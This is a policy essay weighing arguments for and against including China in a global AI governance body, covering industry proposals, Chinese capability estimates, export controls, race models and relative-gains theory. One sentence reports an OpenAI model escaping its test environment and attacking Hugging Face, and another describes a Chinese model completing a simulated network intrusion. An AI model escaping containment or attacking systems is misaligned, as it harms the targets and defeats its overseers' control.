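# Including China in a global AI governance body: the arguments for and against

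## What would it mean to include China in a global AI governance body?

A global AI governance body is a standing international organisation that sets, monitors or enforces rules for artificial intelligence, or advises governments on them. Weak versions already exist, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The panel gives advice, and Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so neither is much like a regulator. China is the main rival of the United States in AI and home to several companies that a regulator would need to oversee, so anyone who wants a stronger body has to decide early whether to include it. Some people would exclude China, and those who would include it disagree widely about what its role should be.

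OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made one such offer on 13 May 2026, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that it would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. President Trump had landed in Beijing the same day for talks with Xi Jinping. According to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Lehane argued that AI "transcends" the usual trade disputes, and that the United States could use its technical lead to build an organisation in which other countries, including China, might "potentially participate". His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites and has China as a member. He suggested a more modest first step of linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation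 (CAISI) with the AI safety institutes that other governments have been setting up.

"Potentially participate" is a weak commitment, but some readers took it to mean much more. The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026) described China as a "co-equal stakeholder" in the plan, which is hard to reconcile with a body that the United States leads. American officials were less enthusiastic. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, thought talks with Beijing were worth exploring, perhaps on cyber standards. But in an interview quoted in Fox Business's *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* (2026), Sacks added that each country still had to protect itself against the other, so the results would be "a little bit limited". Trump rejected global governance in September, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation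 on AI* (2026).

### How the offer changed over the summer

Five weeks after the Washington briefing, Lehane described a different membership. AI executives had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced democracies, at Évian in France on 17 June. Afterwards, Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work out standards together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). OpenAI has described the network of safety institutes in the same way in *Keeping America out in front on AI*, which calls for the institutes to cooperate so that "democracies and like-minded nations" can share evaluations.

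The executives' lunch remarks about China are known only second-hand. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they proposed a coalition that excludes China. That account relies on a CNBC source, who had linked the exclusion to remarks by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, about access to advanced models and trade in chips. Quartz (2026) reported a narrower request from Amodei, that governments jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree among themselves who may use the strongest models. The difference matters because a government can refuse to sell a rival its best chips and still serve with that rival on a safety committee.

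In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted by SiliconANGLE in *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). On that wording, China would qualify for access if it followed the rules. Two weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, quoted the same sentence in support of a global approach "built on democratic values", without mentioning China. A requirement for democratic values would exclude a state that follows the rules but is not a democracy.

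Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a third design on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. At first, AI companies would voluntarily submit their strongest models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, companies would have to pass them to sell their models in the United States. In a serious enough situation, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

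Hassabis never names China, but his framework could apply to the strongest models whatever their country of origin. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to submit its model for testing, while the Chinese government would have no say over the tests. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that China has no clear reason to heed an American standards body. Hassabis presents the body only as a starting point for international standards, and wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body, CNA reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026).

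OpenAI returned to the subject on 21 September, when it called for the United States to lead a global effort on standards, as eNCA reported in *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026). The standards would extend to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better ones. In *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), Gizmodo asked whether Beijing would be happy to trust American definitions.

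The US and Chinese governments, meanwhile, were discussing something much smaller than an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had talked that weekend about notifying each other when an AI incident reached the level of a national security risk (Curi, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about working with China and saw communication as a "starting place" (Capelouto, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, 2026).

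### The things a body would govern

All these proposals concern *frontier models*, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. That level rises every few months, so Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on a set of tests and keep updating the tests.

Developers train and run such models with *compute*, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to UN panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States tries to preserve this lead mainly through *export controls*, legal limits on selling chips and chip-making equipment abroad. In June 2026 the US government applied similar controls to models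 themselves, cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. A promise of access "for those who follow the rules" therefore matters to America's allies as well as its rivals.

Controls on access do little to restrict an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are released. Hassabis told Axios that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

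An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. CAISI does this work in the United States and has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It is a small technical office and does not enforce rules. A network of such offices would mostly exchange test methods and results.

### What the body does, and where China sits

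In May, Lehane suggested two quite different institutions, a body like the IAEA and a network of safety institutes. The IAEA sends inspectors into countries' facilities, while a network of institutes could begin with its members exchanging emails. Much of the disagreement about China comes from people picturing different bodies, so it helps to go through what a body might do, from the least to the most demanding job.

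A global AI governance body might only advise. The UN panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their first report because, they argued, doing so would politicise the evidence. A standards body goes further and writes the tests that a safe model should pass. Altman pointed to aviation safety and international finance as precedents, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. Standards can also spread without a common organisation, since a government can adopt a compatible rule at home. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* refers to countries developing compatible safety frameworks.

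Sharing incident reports requires more trust, since a government has to admit to a failure that its rival may not have noticed. The parties also need a common scale for rating how serious an incident is, and OpenAI's September proposal included one.

A body with inspection powers could send people into sites to look. The nuclear comparison is weakest here because developers train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders can see very little, as SiliconANGLE noted in its account of Altman's article. A more powerful body could also restrict development. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should "slow or stop", which would require somebody to make that decision and enforce it. The most ambitious body would build AI jointly, and its members would share the chips, the researchers and the finished model, much as European states pool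 money and physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva.

China's role can vary just as widely. A guest, as Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea were at the Évian summit, can speak, but the hosts decide whether to invite it again the next year. An ordinary member has a vote and obligations under a charter that others may have written; Lehane's May proposal comes closest to this. A co-equal founder helps write the charter, including the voting rules that every later member must accept. A host or leader has the headquarters or the top post, and therefore considerable influence over staff and agenda. China has taken this position in WAICO. In the chapters that follow, "inclusion" can mean any of these roles, with the relevant one named each time.

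Including China could mean seating a Chinese scientist on an advisory panel like the UN's, or giving the Chinese government a veto on the board of an inspectorate that can enter data centres and halt the training of a model. The scientist would be one of forty members on a panel that makes no recommendations. If she took instructions from Beijing, she might manage to water down a paragraph. From its seat on the board, the government could block a visit to a laboratory in Hangzhou, read the findings from one in Texas, and delay any ruling against itself indefinitely. An argument that is decisive against the veto therefore has little force against including the scientist.

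Those examples differ in both the powers of the body and the rank of the seat, and the results are less obvious when only one of these changes. If the body keeps its inspectorate but China has no veto, China has to open its own data centres to inspection in exchange for what it learns about other countries'. A panel with no formal powers becomes a concern if China hosts it, funds it and chooses the chair, because governments with few experts of their own may treat its reports as settled science.

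Those governments have their own stake in whether China is included. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, looks at the rival American, Chinese and UN schemes of July 2026 from the perspective of countries that will probably never host a frontier laboratory. For them, choosing a scheme means choosing whose architecture to make legitimate. By joining, they would also endorse China's inclusion or exclusion.

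### Three objections

**The strategic objection** starts from a premise that many advocates of cooperation share. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opens with the claim that the countries that harness AI successfully will shape the economics and geopolitics of the century. If so, the United States and its allies have to care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain from cooperation compared with China. An agreement that makes both sides safer can still be a bad one if it closes the gap between them. Membership would let Chinese officials see test methods and incident reports and, on terms like Altman's, perhaps give them access to the models. In return China would promise restraint, but verification, the means of checking that parties keep an agreement, is weak. A secret Chinese programme might not have to answer to courts, reporters or its own staff, whereas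 an American company that broke the rules would. If China broke its promise, the United States, which has most of the world's compute, would have slowed down while China had not.

**The normative objection** is that rules for AI carry political values in their definitions of harm, misuse, or a safe answer to a question about the government. It would hold even if China were weak and scrupulously honest. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports Altman's call for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI", which rests on the same idea. Chinese officials defend digital sovereignty, each state's right to choose its own technology path and to control information on its territory. A rule that respects that principle cannot condemn censorship by AI. Democratic governments could therefore end up endorsing either rules so vague that they mean little or precise rules that are wrong because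 Beijing had to accept them.

**The capture objection** is that, in the years after the founding, China would gradually steer the body to its own ends, against the body's stated purpose. The work of international organisations depends heavily on drafting texts, filling posts and attending meetings, which favours a government that knows what it wants and will want the same thing in fifteen years. China has a settled doctrine and a single party to carry it out. American policy can reverse with an election, Europeans have to agree among themselves first, and many poorer countries can spare only one overworked diplomat for the whole subject. Chinese officials could capture the body without rigging a vote. They would write the first drafts, fill the posts that others left vacant and pay for the training courses, until the body's working definitions were theirs.

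## Why would anyone want China inside?

The usual reason for wanting China in a global AI governance body is practical and doesn't require liking its government. If a Chinese company can build a dangerous model, rules that bind only American companies leave much of the danger in place. After Britain invited China to its 2023 summit on AI safety, Horsfall argued in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that efforts to reduce extreme risks are futile without a global consensus. "Futile" goes too far, since a rule that covers most of the strong developers still does some good, though how much depends on how strong the others are.

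### How far behind Chinese developers are

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By mid-August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking and cost much less than the premium American models.

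K3 did worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, tested it on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never became able to run code of its choice on the target. The strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. Still, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real company would usually be harder to break into, but K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

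Chinese developers have since brought out newer models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and DeepSeek, whose cheap models had caused American technology shares to fall in early 2025, upgraded its V4.1-Flash. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), both benefited from *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, in this case those of GPT-6 Astra. Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, released GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

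Most outside estimates put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the US frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models from all countries four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

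The top American and Chinese models differ little in score, but even a small difference can take half a year to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. If the estimates in months are about right, rules that covered only American laboratories would govern each new capability for roughly half a year before a Chinese developer could offer it outside the rules, which is a useful but short delay.

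It would be hard to reach China's AI developers without their government, because there are so many of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three American companies competing at the frontier with dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, including a food-delivery giant. The number of Chinese developers may be falling. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe a dramatic drop in the number of models on show at July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, from just over a hundred a year earlier. Even so, a G7 leader can meet the heads of most frontier American companies in one sitting, while nobody outside the Chinese government can do the same with China's developers.

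### What open weights add

K3 is an open-weight model, so criminals in any country can download it too. Britain's institute, quoted in The Decoder, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has already been downloaded nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House.

The best time to check an open-weight model is therefore before its release, when only the developer has it. China's government has the most direct authority over Chinese developers. In July the press reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no pressure to stop releasing their weights. If the government can restrict downloads for strategic reasons, it can also require developers to test whether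 a model would help someone make biological weapons before they release it.

Stopping every open-weight release would also do harm. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in its defence after a proprietary American model refused to help. A governance body with nobody from the open-weight side could easily write a rule that denies defenders access to such models.

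China's cooperation is valuable for these reasons, but it may not require a seat. A bilateral agreement, or a Chinese law passed for China's own reasons, could also commit Beijing to testing models before release. A seat adds most when the tests have to be the same everywhere, or when each side wants to see the other's results.

### When restraint depends on confidence

Game theory gives another reason for inclusion. Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state that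 was certain its rival would restrain would still do better by racing.

If racing by either side or both brings a probability *q* of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 10, every outcome except mutual restraint gets worse for each side by 10*q* on average. Against a rival that restrains, a state then gets 3 for restraint and 4 − 10*q* for racing, so restraint is better once *q* exceeds 0.1. Above that threshold, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium too. Against a rival that races, a state gets −10*q* for restraint and 1 − 10*q* for racing, so racing is better by 1 however large *q* is.

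With *q* at 0.2, the average payoffs are these, with the American figure first:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Both governments now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each will still race if it expects the other to. Each government's choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. The expected payoff is 3*p* − 10*q*(1 − *p*) for restraint and 3*p* + 1 − 10*q* for racing, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(10*q*). That threshold is about 83 per cent when *q* is 0.12, 50 per cent when *q* is 0.2, and 20 per cent when *q* is 0.5.

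A governance body could raise *p* by sending inspectors, collecting incident reports and publishing who has kept the rules, assuming it can detect cheating. It can do little of this if it admits only one of two rivals. American and Chinese officials would still have to guess at what each other's laboratories were doing. Each side distrusts the other. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese participants in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

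Some of the example's omissions change the answer. It gives both governments the same estimate of *q*. If Washington believes *q* is 0.2 and Beijing believes it is 0.05, Beijing expects 3.5 from racing alone, which beats 3, so it races, and Washington does best to race too. The two sides therefore need common evidence about the danger as well as confidence in each other, which is an argument for joint testing. The example also assumes that two racers are no more likely to cause a disaster than one. If a second racer raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.35, a state facing a racer would get −2 for restraint and −2.5 for racing, and would hold back even without any assurance that the other side would do the same.

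Real governments also choose repeatedly, can restrain themselves partially, and have companies with their own plans. They start from unequal positions, and the payoff of 4 assumes that the winner can benefit from winning. A government that counts its rival's loss as its own gain will find racing more attractive than the table suggests.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, which also grows when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. Telling two rivals that they are nearly level could speed both of them up, whereas evidence that both are keeping the rules should ease the pressure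 to race. A body that includes China would therefore do better to exchange safety findings and compliance records than rankings of capability.

China may not be racing at all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors have constructed the story of a race almost entirely by themselves. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one of several long-term goals.

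If that is right, *p* should be higher than many Americans assume, and mutual restraint should be easier to reach. But the evidence covers only what China does and says in public. It also comes from a period when Chinese developers could not get all the chips they wanted, so China may have looked restrained without having decided to be.

### Do Chinese institutions take severe risks seriously?

Some Chinese institutions are working on catastrophic risks for their own sake, which makes confidence in China's restraint easier to justify. In February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to years of lobbying by scientists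 and advisers who had warned about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

CnAISDA is a coalition with very little staff or power of its own, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. It mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, but several of its members do. They test for content the Chinese government dislikes and for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues could not always establish how good those tests were. They suspect that the government backed CnAISDA largely to get a place in international discussions. They also find it puzzling that the members include an industrial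 development centre with little record in AI, which may be there to argue for growth.

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI safe. Chinese policy holds that AI should stay under human control, which Chatham House notes means control by Party bodies in practice. A leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo, who recounts this in Graylin and colleagues, also describes how Chinese safety organisations divide the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools, including OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. Groups in Beijing work on which risks to test for, including loss of human control and extinction.

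Graylin went to the same conference and was less impressed. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They paid little attention to biological or chemical misuse, and the laboratories paid hardly any to loss of control. Developers treat safety as compliance with rules they already find burdensome. Some added that American chip controls make things worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing. They have an interest in making that argument, though it may be true.

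The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies. The problem is that the connection between these groups is weak. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has no known legal power to demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, and its findings don't automatically affect whether a regulator approves one. It also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Moonshot released K3 with safeguards that let testers use it for offensive hacking, which suggests that the researchers' worries have done little to constrain the companies so far.

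China has had rules for generative AI since 2023 that require disclosures before and after release, though they mainly cover prohibited and politically sensitive content. If the leadership wants tests for dangerous capabilities, adding them to this system would be easier than building a new one. For now, the evidence supports talking to Chinese safety experts as serious colleagues, but it gives much less reason to believe that a promise from them would restrain a Chinese company.

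Preventing misuse of AI may be a good place to start. Graylin thinks Chinese regulators are unlikely to support proposals about AI escaping human control, but might support proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Several people in Shanghai brought up an IAEA-style standard for safety testing unprompted.

### The people who live under the rules

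One argument for including China is that people should have some say in AI rules that affect which tools they can use and what happens to their jobs. This would apply to China's roughly 1.4 billion people even if no Chinese company had ever built a strong model. Some 320 million work in the country's gig economy without the usual labour protections or welfare, according to Chatham House, which makes job losses from AI a sensitive subject there.

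Many people outside China also have a stake in Chinese models. A hospital or small company in a poor country can run an open Chinese model on its own terms and for much less than an American one. If a body of rich democracies restricted open weights, it would take that option away from people who, like China, had no seat. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, most non-government groups ranked safety first in their submissions, while governments gave priority to capacity building, which means skills, data and affordable computing power. China has made capacity building its main offer to developing countries, with 5,000 training places over five years.

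This is a good argument for a wide membership but a fairly weak one for giving China a special position. It applies just as well to Nigeria or Bangladesh, and it supports a voice and perhaps a vote, but hardly a veto. China's delegate would speak for a government that Chinese citizens did not elect, but excluding the delegate would leave those citizens with no representative at all.

### Could the United States use its lead instead?

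Many Americans would reply that the United States is ahead and can set the rules on its own. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called in July for tighter export controls to extend the lead. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a safety argument for having a lead. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to make its systems safe, then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength.

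Recent evidence shows that US chip controls hurt Chinese AI companies. These companies had been using foreign data centres to rent American chips that they could not legally import. On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule on remote access to such chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule requires licences for clusters equivalent to about 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5,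 in November but may not release it until 2027.

American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns. The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimate their own lag at roughly three to six months and think it could reach nine if they lost distillation completely.

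A nine-month lead is better than a six-month one, but it is temporary, and Chinese developers are working around the chip shortage. Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones, so the company links as many as 8,192 of them into a single system. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, and Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware. China will make its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2028, according to American congressional projections. Graylin concludes that the controls work narrowly but are losing ground more broadly.

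*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the question should be how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, not how large it is today. If most Chinese progress comes from distilled American models and smuggled chips, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and the United States could keep its lead through a long slowdown without anyone's consent. If most of it is homegrown, a nine-month pause would use up a nine-month lead.

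The evidence on this is mixed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. But when American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 that way, researchers replied that there was no good evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

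Rendall and colleagues raise political doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires China to refrain from drastic action as the United States approaches superintelligence, and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the current one would.

A lead also doesn't protect against models that are already good enough to do harm. K3 was well behind the frontier when it broke through the simulated corporate network. Stronger American models may help defenders find and repair weaknesses first, but every hospital and water company then has to install the repairs before somebody with a downloaded model attacks.

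The lead does give Washington something to bargain with. Chinese participants in Shanghai asked most often for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. If Huawei's engineers and the congressional forecasters are right about the chips, Washington's bargaining position will be weaker in 2028 than it is now.

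## Would membership help a rival and bind only the honest side?

A government that uses its lead as a bargaining chip has to be ready to give up some of it, and many Americans doubt that China would offer enough in return. They have four separate worries. An agreement could benefit both countries but help China more. Joint tests and inspections could teach Chinese engineers things they don't yet know. American companies might follow the rules because someone would expose violations, while Chinese companies broke them unnoticed. And Beijing might negotiate for years without intending to sign, if the talks slowed the Americans down.

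A remedy for one of these can make another worse. Stricter inspections make cheating harder, but they also give the inspectors more to learn.

### When both gain but one gains more

The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the worry about relative gains as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state's satisfaction with an agreement is U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 1, the United States values the agreement at 1 and signs. If k is 2, it values the agreement at −1 and refuses. But if China conceded one unit of its gain to the United States, both would gain 4 and the United States would sign however large its k. Concern about relative gains is therefore more often a reason to demand better terms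 than to refuse a deal.

The size of k depends on what a rival could do with its gains. Americans hardly mind if Canada gains slightly more from a trade agreement. AI may be very different. Rendall and colleagues describe how a sudden acceleration in AI progress could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a state could survive coming second, however unpleasant that would be, and k should be lower.

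Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the fear of a rival gaining more from cooperation matters most when there are only two rivals. When there are many states of similar size, a state that refuses a good deal falls behind all those that accept similar ones, a risk that doesn't exist when there are only two. The United States and China are close to the two-rival case because no third country is near them in AI. Broad membership wouldn't change this much, since adding Kenya or Norway to a body doesn't add a third competitor at the frontier.

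Anthropic has been one of the more forceful advocates of protecting the American lead. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, it urges democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could close the gap. Feith (2026), a former US national security official, told senators that the Trump administration "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China".

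The same fear exists in China. Zhang (2026) translated a blog post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone. "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that," Liu wrote. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one.

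Some writers doubt that the contest is so close to zero-sum. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces the zero-sum view to the belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first will turn it into lasting strategic advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that any lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety rules, and notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Test scores understate the gap, but a lead of months is still a poor reason to give up safety rules indefinitely.

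Whether a freeze on frontier development would favour China depends on what would happen without one. If Chinese developers are catching up, a freeze preserves an American lead that would otherwise disappear. If American companies are about to pull away, perhaps because their models are speeding up their research, a freeze keeps China from falling further behind. Two governments that are each optimistic about their own developers could both conclude that a freeze helps the other side, in which case neither would sign. Such disagreements are likely because AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

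### What Dario Amodei says about China

Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow AI down, cooperate with China and keep China behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps that need not be taken strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

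In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He thought these measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

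In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restates the third step as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a footnote, he applauds the White House for its steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and for encouraging further cooperation.

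Part 2 also answers the objection that safety rules would let China win the race. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that there are other ways to restrain China, that fear of China has to be weighed against the need for safety, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three export-control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

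*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warned against unilateral American delays. This sounds more open to a pause than "undesirable" did a few weeks earlier, but promising to support a verified freeze commits him to little if he thinks one is infeasible.

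China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

Countries can cooperate with a rival while competing with it. In 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them, and the 1987 treaty abolished the whole class. But NATO was offering to give up its new missiles, whereas "holding the line" suggests that the chip controls would stay whatever China agreed to. China would then gain only slower American progress at the frontier and a lower risk of disaster. That may be enough, though Amodei's critics in Beijing can fairly ask what they would get. Zhuang (2026),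 in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that China's technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it, much like their American counterparts.

### What inspectors would learn

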